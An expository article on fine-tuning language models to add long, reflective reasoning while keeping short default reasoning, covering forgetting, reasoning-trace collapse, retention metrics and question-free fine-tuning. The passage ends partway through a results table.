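# Adding a new reasoning pattern to a language model without losing its default behaviour

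## What it means for a model to have a default way of reasoning

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already finished its general training. Developers use it to teach a model a new subject, format or reasoning pattern (a recognisable way of working towards an answer). A model that learns a new reasoning pattern often stops using its old one, even though nobody meant to remove it. For example, a model that used to answer simple sums in a line may write several hundred words about every sum after training on long worked solutions. Similarly, training on answers that show no working may cause a model to stop reasoning before it answers.

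### Probabilities, responses and defaults

A language model, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it, takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, to every next token, which may be a word or a piece of one.) In their example the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A chat assistant works the same way, with the user's prompt as the opening text and the response as its continuation. If *x* is the prompt, *y* the response and *θ* the model's weights (the numbers that training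 adjusts), then

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.

A model gives a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Its default behaviour is that distribution on ordinary prompts, which are prompts that do not ask for any particular way of responding. For example, "What is 17 times 6?" is an ordinary prompt, but it stops being one if "give only the number" is added. A model reasons briefly by default if brief responses hold most of the probability on ordinary prompts, so how well supported this claim is depends on which prompts were used to test it.

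A model's defaults can be subtle, and training can change them unnoticed. A speaker who says that some of the guests have left usually means that not all of them have, although the sentence would still be logically true if they all had. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) measured how often models favour that everyday reading, using the probabilities of the answers with no reasoning beforehand. The base version of the open model OLMo-3 favoured it in 75.6% of items. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning reduced this to 39.7%, while reinforcement learning on mathematics, which scores a model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely, produced 78.2% from the same base model. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, also trained on reasoning traces, favoured the everyday reading in 85.9% of items, compared with 41.0% for its base model, so the direction of such shifts is hard to predict.

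### Having an ability and using it

A model's default way of reasoning is poor evidence of what it can do. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) reports that adding the words "Let's think step by step" before each answer gave much better results on arithmetic, symbolic and logical problems, without any further training. The models could already reason in steps, but did not do so when given only the question.

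Changing how tokens are selected can also reveal reasoning that a model doesn't produce by default, even when the prompt stays the same. Programs commonly generate text greedily, taking the most probable token each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) instead started the response with each of the *k* most probable first tokens in turn, and reasoning paths appeared among the alternatives. A less likely first token can therefore be enough to make a model reason differently from its default. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) builds on this procedure, continuing greedily from each alternative opening, and extends it to questions with free-form answers.

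Overwriting occurs when a newly trained behaviour replaces a default, whether or not the model keeps the old ability. Suppression is overwriting in which the model keeps the old ability but ordinary prompts no longer bring it out.

The distinction also applies to the new pattern, which training may install or only switch on. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each paired with a reasoning model made from it. They left the base model's weights unchanged and nudged its internal activity towards particular reasoning steps, such as checking a result, at moments chosen using the reasoning model. This closed about 76% of the performance gap between the two models when the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% when it had been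 trained by supervised learning on another model's reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while supervised training installs new ones. The first conclusion seems better supported than the second. Closing the gap shows that the base model already had the abilities, but failing to close it may only show that the nudges were too crude, and recovery did rise to 15–20% in the supervised pairs with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

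### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on a fixed set of example responses, which the model learns to predict token by token. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, define the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, for a prompt *x* and an example response of *n* tokens. Written out, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n)$$

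where $p_t$ is the model's probability for token *t* of the example, given the prompt and the example's earlier tokens.

For each token of the example, the formula adds a penalty that grows as the model's probability for that token shrinks. Suppose the example continues "So long and thanks for" with "all", and the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44. The penalty is then 0.82. If training raises the probability to 0.90, the penalty drops to 0.11, and the other continuations, which shared 0.56, now share 0.10. They lost probability because the total is always one, even though nothing in the example marked them as wrong.

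The same arithmetic applies to whole ways of answering. If every example answers a question at length, training makes long answers to those questions more probable and short ones less probable. Every token counts equally in the loss, so each token in "Wait" or "Let me check another way" counts as much as a token in the result. The loss also doesn't include prompts outside the training set or compare the model with the original, so it doesn't control how behaviour changes on other prompts. Some change is usual, because the same weights serve every prompt.

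One can measure how far the behaviour has moved with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over the same set of responses:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence of one distribution, *P*, from another, *Q*, is zero when the two are identical and grows as *P* puts more probability on outcomes that *Q* makes unlikely. Suppose a model answers easy sums briefly 80% of the time and at length 20% of the time, and tuning changes this to 10% and 90%. If these are the only two outcomes, the divergence of the tuned model from the original is 1.15. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives 1.36, so the order matters. Some training methods add a KL term to the loss, but plain SFT does not.

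SFT also usually uses off-policy data, meaning text from any source other than the model in its current state, such as a person, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. Text that the model writes in its current state is on-policy. Off-policy training teaches the model to continue passages that it might never have begun. Several research groups have blamed this for the damage that SFT does to earlier behaviour. Joshi and colleagues disagree, citing experiments in which lower learning rates and smaller batches gave similar gains on the new task with little or no loss elsewhere.

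LoRA fine-tunes a model by training far fewer parameters. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two small trained matrices, so that $W = W_0 + BA$. The lecture *Finetuning and Adaptation* (2026) explains that $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins with exactly its original behaviour. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which contains about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 LoRA trains only 65,536. The model's behaviour can still change during training because its response depends on the sum $W$. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a compressed variant of LoRA, and its step-by-step accuracy on school mathematics fell.

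### Catastrophic forgetting

The underlying problem is much older than today's language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit, until it knew them all, and then trained it on the 17 sums that add two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five rounds of the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. People in comparable experiments with word lists forget gradually. Roger Ratcliff soon found the same collapse in other networks, and French traces it to the single set of shared weights that also lets such networks generalise. Hetherington and Seidenberg later measured how long a network took to relearn what it had lost. It often took very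 little time, so some of the forgetting was shallow, which matters a good deal for reasoning models, though later work found that not all forgetting is shallow.

### Short and long reasoning on one sum

Any reasoning that a model writes out is called a chain of thought. *QFFT, Question-Free Fine-Tuning for Adaptive Reasoning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls a chain of thought short if it goes directly to the answer and long if it includes reflection, such as checking, backtracking and self-correction.

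A single response can show both a short chain of thought and a long one. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports how QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, answered the question in the title. The first 39 tokens state that 2 plus 3 equals 5, which is about all that a short chain of thought could contain here. The response then continues to 901 tokens and reaches the answer twelve more times, by counting objects, subtracting to check, converting to binary and Roman numerals, and checking whether modular arithmetic might change the result. Similarly, in an example from the survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, used 619 tokens to add 1 and 2, and wrote along the way, "Wait, does that mean 1 plus 2 equals 3?"

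### Why one model needs several behaviours

Measurements by Chen and colleagues on three sets of mathematics problems show the drawbacks of using one pattern for everything, although doing so would be simpler. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens per response.

| Model and usual pattern | Elementary school (ASDIV) | Grade school (GSM8K) | Competition (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|---|
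| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, short | 95.6%, 166 | 92.6%, 220 | 75.4%, 553 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, short | 96.3%, 213 | 95.8%, 317 | 86.8%, 593 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, long | 96.9%, 742 | 94.8%, 773 | 93.0%, 2,408 |
| DeepSeek-R1, long | 97.1%, 845 | 96.4%, 1,056 | 96.4%, 2,704 |

On the easiest problems, the long reasoners used 3.5 to 5 times as many tokens and scored at most 1.5 percentage points higher. On the competition problems, they led by 6 to 21 points. These are four different models, so the gaps reflect more than the reasoning pattern, but the other differences can't easily explain the contrast between the first column and the last.

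Newer reasoning models still produce a lot of unnecessary reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models generated 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) also found substantial overthinking in all six open models it measured, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters.

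A model also has to keep following the user's instructions. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long reasoning, its score on a test for made-up claims fell from 55.2 to 25.5 with one training set and to 8.9 with another. They attributed this to poor instruction following, since the scoring program could not find an answer in most of the responses. The 32-billion-parameter version's score fell far less, from 75.3 to 60.5 and 62.2.

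Refusal is a default in the strictest sense, because the model has to decline a harmful request without a reminder from the user. Joshi and colleagues test nine earlier capabilities after fine-tuning, including refusal of harmful prompts, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals), coding and general knowledge. They call improvement on the new task "gain" and preservation of the earlier capabilities "retention".

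A developer who wants to find the source of a wrong answer, or a reviewer who wants to catch a bad step before anyone acts on it, needs the model to write its reasoning down. Written steps are imperfect evidence of how a model arrived at its answer. Lobo and colleagues cut the reasoning short or replaced part of it with filler to see whether the answer changed, and found that fine-tuning on average weakened the link between the reasoning and the answer. Such tests are possible only when the model writes its reasoning down.

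### Two directions of damage

When a developer trains an ordinary model on questions paired with long, reflective answers, long reasoning can displace short reasoning, so that the model reflects on every question, even 2 plus 3. Liu and colleagues call this effect "override". Their remedy, question-free fine-tuning, removes the questions from the training examples.

A reasoning model can stop reasoning before it answers if it is trained on ordinary questions and answers with no reasoning traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) named this effect in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, after studying four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They point out that such data contains no signal to preserve the reasoning, so a model can reduce its loss by going straight to the answer.

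The second kind of damage, where the model stops reasoning, is easier to miss. A developer can spot a model that deliberates over trivial sums by its long responses and higher running costs. A model that has stopped reasoning is faster and cheaper than before, and it may still answer the developer's test questions correctly, so a developer who scores only final answers can mistake the loss for an improvement.

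## Recording the default and measuring whether it survives

To show that a default survived training, a developer has to compare the tuned model with a record of the original. The developer has to make that record before training, with the same prompts, sampling settings and scoring program as the later test.

### What to record before training

| Record | How | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right or wrong for every question, not only the total | How the model reached the answer |
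| Response length | Tokens per response, with easy and hard questions kept apart | Whether extra tokens are reflection or a fuller explanation |
| Share of long reasoning | Percentage of responses with checking, backtracking or self-correction | Whether the question needed it |
| Instruction following | Percentage of responses that obey a stated constraint, such as a word limit | Behaviour when the prompt sets no constraint |
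| Refusals | Percentage of harmful requests refused, and of harmless ones that resemble them | Harmful detail that follows an opening refusal |
| Reasoning format | Percentage of responses with a complete, separate reasoning trace | Whether the reasoning is correct |

Only ordinary prompts can reveal a model's default behaviour, and published evaluations often add instructions. Liu and colleagues told their models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, so their figures describe how a model responds when asked to reason. Twist and colleagues used no system prompt, but they did ask for a boxed answer in mathematics and chemistry. Asking for a boxed answer makes scoring much easier, but it makes sense to run part of the test without that instruction.

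The sampling settings also affect the measurement. Twist and colleagues generated one response per question greedily, which removes random variation but shows only one of the responses the model could give. Liu and colleagues drew 16 responses per question with some randomness, which comes closer to describing the model's distribution of responses. Both groups allowed about 32,000 tokens. A much lower limit would cut off long responses and make a working model look broken.

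A baseline can be surprisingly poor. Before Twist and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-R1-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, it gave a complete reasoning trace on 93.8% of grade-school mathematics questions but only 57.4% of chemistry questions. A developer who first measured the chemistry figure after training would probably blame the training. With 256 questions per test, the 95% interval around the chemistry figure is about 6 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell whether a drop of 2 or 3 points is real.

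### Telling short reasoning from long

Length is the easiest signal to collect, but it can mislead. Qwen3-8B is a hybrid model, meaning that a marker in the prompt switches it between a thinking and a non-thinking mode. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that on competition problems the model averaged 11,394 tokens in thinking mode and 4,062 in non-thinking mode. The non-thinking responses still contained reflection, even though their shorter length suggests that the switch worked. This is an example of thinking leakage, in which long, reflective reasoning appears in the non-thinking mode.

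Counting reflective words is a more direct test, for hybrid and ordinary models alike. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) gives a list precise enough to copy. It matches whole words, ignoring capitals:

- "wait", "but wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "actually"
- "let me" followed by "check", "verify", "think" or any word beginning with "re-", such as "reconsider"
- "no" with a comma at the start of a sentence.

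Overlapping matches count once, so "but wait" adds one, not two. The list will produce some false positives, since "actually" is common in ordinary explanations and a word problem may involve a wait for a bus. It also misses reflection in other wording or languages. Longer responses have more chances to match, so the count per thousand tokens is worth recording alongside the count per response.

*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) checked a similar word count against a model judge, a second language model that reads each response and classifies it. Across Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the judge classified 92–100% of the non-thinking responses flagged by the word count as containing implicit reasoning. False alarms therefore seem rare on these models. The figure doesn't measure how many leaks the word count missed, because it covers only flagged responses.

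A judge needs a clear rule for telling leakage from a well-organised answer. The rubric in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), written for hybrid models that also take images, distinguishes them by whether the response exposes the model's indecision. If a user asks which way an object faces, "It seems to face left—no, looking again, it should face right" counts as leakage. A response can use headings such as "Step 1" and "Step 2" without counting as leakage if it explains the matter to the user without self-talk or self-correction.

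Both tests use only the text, so penalising reflective words or long responses during training can improve the scores without removing the behaviour. Some recent work therefore adds other evidence. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* uses token probabilities to score a response as if it were the content of a thinking block. These scores separated the original model's thinking text from its non-thinking responses every time. *Thinking Leakage* (2026), a separate study, also looks for leakage in the model's internal representations.

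### Matching the reasoning to the question

A model that reasons at length on 40% of questions may be choosing well or choosing at random. Liu and colleagues measure the difference with Reasoning Adaptability Cohen's Kappa (RAK), a score of how well a model's choice of short or long reasoning matches question difficulty. It adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. A question counts as solvable if the original model, which reasons briefly, answers it correctly. Every question then falls into one of four groups:

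| | Tuned model reasons briefly | Tuned model reasons at length |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable with short reasoning | TP | FN |
| Not solvable with short reasoning | FP | TN |

If *N* is the number of questions, the observed agreement $p_o$, the agreement expected by chance $p_e$ and the score are

$$p_o = \frac{TP + TN}{N}$$

$$p_e = \frac{(TP+FP)(TP+FN) + (FN+TN)(FP+TN)}{N^2}$$

$$\mathrm{RAK} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

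Suppose 70 of the 100 questions on a test can be solved with short reasoning. A model that always reasons at length has TP = 0, FN = 70, FP = 0 and TN = 30. It makes the right choice on the 30 hard questions, so $p_o$ is 0.30. But $p_e$ is (0 × 70 + 100 × 30) / 10,000, which is also 0.30, so RAK is 0.

A model that reasons briefly on 60 of the solvable questions and 8 of the others has TP = 60, FN = 10, FP = 8 and TN = 22. Its $p_o$ is 0.82 and its $p_e$ is (68 × 70 + 32 × 30) / 10,000 = 0.572, so its RAK is 0.248 / 0.428, or about 0.58. Liu and colleagues multiply their scores by 100. On that scale, their models of 3.8 to 32 billion parameters scored below 9 after ordinary SFT and between about 23 and 48 after question-free training.

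RAK has several limitations. One is that a model that always reasons briefly also scores 0, because $p_o$ and $p_e$ are then both 0.70. A score of 0 could therefore mean that long reasoning has completely displaced short reasoning or that the model never learned long reasoning, and only the share of long reasoning can distinguish the two cases.

The score also depends on the mix of questions. If 95 of 100 questions are solvable, and a model reasons briefly on 90 of those and on 3 of the other 5, it makes the right choice 92% of the time but its RAK is only 0.29. This makes scores from tests of different difficulty hard to compare.

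Finally, RAK does not measure whether the tuned model's answers are correct, and it assumes that training left the model's short reasoning as good as before. If short reasoning improves, the model may rightly answer a formerly hard question in a few lines and get a lower score.

### Checking that the reasoning trace is still there

Reasoning models usually write their reasoning inside a marked block and then give the answer. For these models, Twist and colleagues define the valid reasoning rate, which is the share of responses with a complete, non-empty reasoning trace that a program can separate from the answer. They sort every other response into one of three failure types:

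- **Empty:** the markers are there, with nothing between them.
- **Missing:** the program can find no reasoning trace.
- **Truncated:** the reasoning begins but never properly ends.

The four rates add up to 100%. It is worth recording whether each truncated response reached the token limit or stopped earlier, because a higher limit could help only those that reached it.

The program that finds the trace needs testing on each model. Some models' prompt templates already contain the opening marker, so the response contains only the closing one. A program that looks for both would wrongly report a missing trace. Twist and colleagues labelled 100 responses by hand, covering all four outcomes, and their program's output matched every label.

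They also report accuracy among validly reasoned responses only. Overall accuracy combines this figure with the rest:

$$A = v\,a_v + (1 - v)\,a_u$$

where *v* is the valid reasoning rate, $a_v$ the accuracy among validly reasoned responses and $a_u$ the accuracy among the others. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had a valid reasoning rate of 73.0% on chemistry questions and got 39.6% of those responses right. Multiplying the two gives 28.9%, which is its overall accuracy, so the truncated responses contributed essentially no correct answers.

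Comparing the two accuracies helps explain a drop. If the valid reasoning rate falls and $a_v$ holds steady, the model reasons less often but still reasons well when it does. Twist and colleagues treat this pattern as the signature of reasoning-trace collapse. They don't report $a_v$ when there are 10 or fewer valid responses, because it is too unstable.

A steady $a_v$ is limited evidence because it covers only the questions on which the model still reasons, and those could be the easier ones. A valid trace can also be wrong or have no influence on the answer. Twist and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to check valid traces from Qwen3-8B on grade-school mathematics, 100 from before fine-tuning and 100 from after. It rated 94% of the first set and 92% of the second as correct. This suggests that the surviving traces remained mostly correct for one model on one test, but it doesn't show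 that the model relied on them.

### Scoring gain and retention together

Joshi and colleagues turn gain and retention into numbers that a developer can use to choose between training runs:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{tuned}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{original})$$

$$\text{retention} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\text{tuned}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\text{original})$$

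$$\text{joint utility} = \text{gain} + \text{retention}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}$ is accuracy on the new task and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}$ is average accuracy over nine categories of earlier ability. A retention of 0 means the average has not changed, and a negative value means it has fallen. The developer selects the run with the highest joint utility on one set of questions and reports its results on another.

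Joint utility weights gains and losses equally, so a run with a gain of 30 and a retention of −10 scores 20, the same as a run with a gain of 20 and no loss. Where the loss matters more, Joshi and colleagues offer a forgetting budget, in which the researcher sets the largest acceptable loss, say 2 points, and chooses the run with the highest gain within that limit.

Both rules can miss a large drop in a single ability because $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}$ is an average. If the score for refusing harmful requests fell by 18 points and the other eight categories stayed the same, the average would fall by only 2 points, and the run would stay within a 2-point budget. Refusals and instruction following therefore need separate limits.

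A developer who measures retention only with multiple-choice questions could miss most of the damage from fine-tuning. When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, most of the losses appeared in free-response tests, such as those for code, mathematics, instruction following and safety. Scores on tests with fixed answer options stayed comparatively stable.

Running all nine categories for every candidate takes a lot of compute. Joshi and colleagues found that three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led to the same choice of run as the full set on two further training tasks. This supports using a small set to compare candidates, though the chosen model should still be tested on the full set. None of the nine categories measures how long the model reasons, so a model could have perfect retention even if it began writing a thousand words for every simple sum.

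### Why averages hide losses

Averages can also hide losses within a single test. If training makes a model fail 8 questions it used to get right and solve 9 it used to get wrong, accuracy on a 100-question test rises by one point. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the model before and after training question by question. It calls a change from right to wrong "forgetting" and a change from wrong to right "backward transfer", and expresses each as a share of all questions.

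s1.1-7B is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 long reasoning examples. After a correction for guessing, 7.7% of questions had gone from right to wrong and 9.1% from wrong to right. The average would show a gain of only about 1.4 points, even though the outcome had changed on roughly one question in six. The balance of losses and gains also varied by subject. In logic, the model lost 7.2% and gained 13.8%, but in a small "culture" category, with questions on sport and film recommendations, it lost 12.1% and gained 5.7%.

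The correction for guessing matters because most of the tests are multiple-choice. With *k* options per question, and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ before training and $a_{\text{post}}$ after it, Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting that chance alone would produce as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_{\text{post}})$$

and subtract it from the observed share, with zero as the minimum. The fraction estimates how many of the original model's correct answers were lucky guesses.

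This correction is probably too small. A model that knows 220 of 300 four-option questions and guesses the other 80 will get about 20 of the guesses right, for an accuracy of 80%. If it retakes the test with no training in between, it will miss about 15 of those 20, which looks like 5% forgetting. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, because it applies the model's overall error rate to questions that the model doesn't know.

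Harmon and colleagues compared their measure with a stricter one that counts only changes on which two runs agree. The two were highly correlated, so their comparisons between models are more trustworthy than any single low figure. To avoid mistaking random changes for forgetting, a developer can run the original model twice and count how many answers change. Forgetting in the tuned model is meaningful only if it exceeds that number.

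Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Reasoning training that started from base models mostly caused what they call low (below 10%) to moderate (10–20%) forgetting, with large gains in mathematics and logic. Forgetting was worse in some subjects. R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 9.3% overall but 29.0% in the culture category.

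Forgetting ranged from 2.6% to 7.7% when reasoning training started from instruction-tuned models and used only about a thousand examples. With large datasets it ranged from 1.3% to 28.8%, and no single factor explained the spread. Models trained narrowly on mathematics or code tended to forget more than those trained on a mixture, and there was no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These results compare finished models that differ in many ways, so they are weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment.

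Harmon and colleagues measured whether a model could still answer, which is not quite the same as whether it kept its default behaviour. They asked instruction-tuned models to think step by step, so a model that had stopped reasoning on ordinary prompts could still score well.

Scoring errors can also make a model appear to have lost knowledge when it hasn't. Some models trained on code put the right answer in a variable and printed it, or replied with a number where the test required a letter, and a simple scoring program marks such responses wrong. Using a second model to extract the answers corrected some outliers but didn't change the overall trends. Anyone who finds a large loss should read some of the responses that changed from right to wrong before concluding that the model has lost knowledge.

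### Acceptance checklist

The developer should set the limits before training and compare both models on the same prompts. A tuned model is acceptable if:

1. Its gain on unseen questions from the new task is larger than the difference between two runs of the original model.
2. On easy, ordinary prompts, its response length and share of long reasoning remain close to the original's. If it is meant to choose between short and long reasoning, its RAK is also well above 0.
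3. If it is a reasoning model, its valid reasoning rate has not fallen beyond the agreed limit on either the new task or older ones.
4. Instruction following, refusals and every other category each stay within their own limit, whatever the average shows.
5. Few more answers change from right to wrong than when the original model takes the test twice.
6. Someone has read a sample of the changed answers, the invalid traces and the responses flagged for reflection.

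## How training on questions and long answers replaces the default

Training a model only on hard questions can change how it answers easy ones. The toy calculation below uses invented numbers to show why.

Suppose a question is either easy (*d* = 0) or hard (*d* = 1), and the model reasons at length with probability *p*, where

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + w d$$

The left side is the log-odds of long reasoning. *b* affects every question, while *w* affects only hard ones. At first *b* = −3 and *w* = 0, so the model reasons at length on about 5% of both easy and hard questions. A developer then trains it on hard questions with long answers until the log-odds for hard questions reach +3, a probability of about 95%. Those log-odds are *b* + *w*, so each training step raises *b* and *w* by the same amount. Both rise by 3, to *b* = 0 and *w* = 3. The log-odds for easy questions are now 0, so the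 model reasons at length on half of them, although it saw no easy questions in training.

The figure of one half depends on how much easy and hard questions have in common inside the model. If the vector *x* = (1, *d*) represents a question, the log-odds change in the ratio

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{easy}}}{\Delta_{\text{hard}}} = \frac{x_{\text{easy}} \cdot x_{\text{hard}}}{x_{\text{hard}} \cdot x_{\text{hard}}}$$

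which is 1/2 here. If easy questions had *d* = −1 instead, the ratio would be 0 and they would stay at 5%. Nobody knows this overlap for a real model in advance, so a developer has to measure the spillover. Adding easy questions with short answers to the training data should reduce it. In the toy case, training could then settle at *b* = −3 and *w* = 6, which gives 5% on easy questions and 95% on hard ones.

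Popular training sets consist mostly of hard questions. S1.1, for example, pairs 1,000 questions, selected partly for difficulty, with long answers from DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues collected 850 questions from S1.1 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve.

### Replacement in real models

In *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how ordinary SFT on S1.1 changes a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Its average response across three tests of mathematics and science grew from 1,644 to 25,928 characters. On MATH500, where the model already answered 77.4% of questions correctly, accuracy rose to 92.4% and responses became 8.5 times as long.

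Asking for a short answer doesn't necessarily restore the old behaviour. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) trained a student model, apparently Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning and then tested it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The student averaged 8,741 tokens when prompted to think carefully, and still averaged 5,134 when prompted to answer directly without thinking. A second student, trained only on DeepSeek-R1's final answers, wrote 321 tokens when prompted to answer directly.

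Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also make a hybrid model write long responses when its thinking mode is off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that SFT raised Qwen3-8B's average response length in non-thinking mode from 3,719 to 14,028 tokens.

### The override experiment

These measurements show that SFT replaces short reasoning, but not which part of the training example causes this. Liu and colleagues suspected the pairing of questions with long answers. To test this, they deleted the question from a random share of the examples and trained a model on the long responses. They then measured how often the model still reasoned briefly.

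| Training examples that kept their question | Responses with short reasoning |
|---|---|
| None | Over 50% |
| 0.1% | 40.95% |
| 1% | 13.24% |

Liu and colleagues don't name the model or the training set behind these figures. If they used S1.1, 0.1% is one example and 1% is ten.

The ten complete examples made up only 1% of the training data. The other 99% also consisted of long reasoning, so the model had plenty of practice at writing it. The complete examples may only have taught it to use long reasoning when answering a question, so we can't conclude that ten examples can overwrite a default by themselves.

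The experiment also leaves open whether the model tied long reasoning to the questions or to the chat format. For question-free training, Liu and colleagues removed the question and all system prefixes (the standing text that a chat template puts before the conversation). The examples that kept their questions presumably kept these prefixes too. A run that kept the format and removed only the question would help to separate the two. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a similar set-up, which keeps the marker that opens the assistant's turn and drops the user's instruction, but its purpose was to study how pre-trained models follow instructions.

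### Question-free fine-tuning

If the pairing causes the damage, removing every question should prevent most of it. Question-free fine-tuning (QFFT) does this. For a response *y* of *n* tokens, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QFFT}} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The loss is the same as for ordinary SFT, averaged over the same tokens, except that it is no longer conditioned on the question *x*. The model still learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Liu and colleagues kept everything else the same, including a peak learning rate of 0.00001 and six passes through the data, so a developer can adopt the method by editing the training template.

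The QFFT paper interprets the method in two ways. In the first, QFFT is SFT with an empty question. The model learns to reason at length after an empty prompt, and since users never send empty prompts, its behaviour on real questions doesn't change. In the second, QFFT is continued pre-training, in which a model gets better at producing a kind of text by reading more of it, and this is how it learns to reflect.

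The two interpretations conflict, because the first implies that the training has little effect on prompts with questions, while the second implies a general effect. Other evidence favours a general effect. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that models trained on responses alone, without any instructions, began to follow instructions. Those models had no chat default to protect, so this isn't a direct test of QFFT, but it shows that training without prompts can change behaviour on prompts. In the toy calculation, QFFT preserves the default only if training on an empty prompt leaves *b* mostly unchanged.

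The response may also contain some of the question. Long answers often restate the problem, so a model trained on them still has that restatement in its context before the reasoning.

### What makes a QFFT model start reflecting

According to Liu and colleagues, a QFFT model begins with short reasoning and switches to long reasoning when it meets an error or becomes uncertain. In one of their examples, a competition problem about a woman's nine-kilometre walk, the model worked through numbered steps in its usual brief style until it needed the square root of 2,991, which is not a perfect square. It wrote that this suggested a calculation error, then wrote "Wait", rechecked its equations and reached an answer of 204 minutes.

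For this to happen regularly, a habit learned in long reasoning has to carry over to short reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption by having a model continue partial solutions written in the short style. The model reflected in 71.2% of cases when the solution contained an error and in 42.6% when it did not, which shows that a reasoning model can notice errors in short solutions. However, the model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from questions and long answers together. Whether a model trained without questions notices errors as often remains untested.

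They also had GPT-4o classify what happened around the first "wait" in responses from a QFFT model. About 53% of cases were checks of earlier steps and 26% were revisions, and revisions became more common on harder questions. These figures describe what the model does after it switches, but they are weak evidence about why it switches, because a model can check a correct step that it had no reason to doubt. A better test would compare these passages with similar ones where the model carried on without a "wait".

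The QFFT model reasoned at length more often on harder questions. On MATH500, it did so on 7.41% of the easiest questions and 51.12% of the hardest.

### Accuracy, tokens and RAK

Liu and colleagues compared QFFT with SFT on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They trained on S1.1, LIMO (just over 800 mathematics problems) and Bespoke-Stratos (17,000 examples). The table gives averages over GSM8K, MATH500 and the much harder AIME 2025 competition. RAK, their score for how well the choice of short or long reasoning matches difficulty, is on the 100-point scale. The last column gives the saving, recalculated from their figures.

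| Model and data | Accuracy, SFT → QFFT | Tokens, SFT → QFFT | RAK, SFT → QFFT | Reported saving | Pooled saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, S1.1 | 63.2% → 62.8% | 8,200 → 5,300 | 1.8 → 34.7 | 50.5% | 35% |
| 7B, LIMO | 61.8% → 61.9% | 8,200 → 6,800 | 2.2 → 33.7 | 33.1% | 17% |
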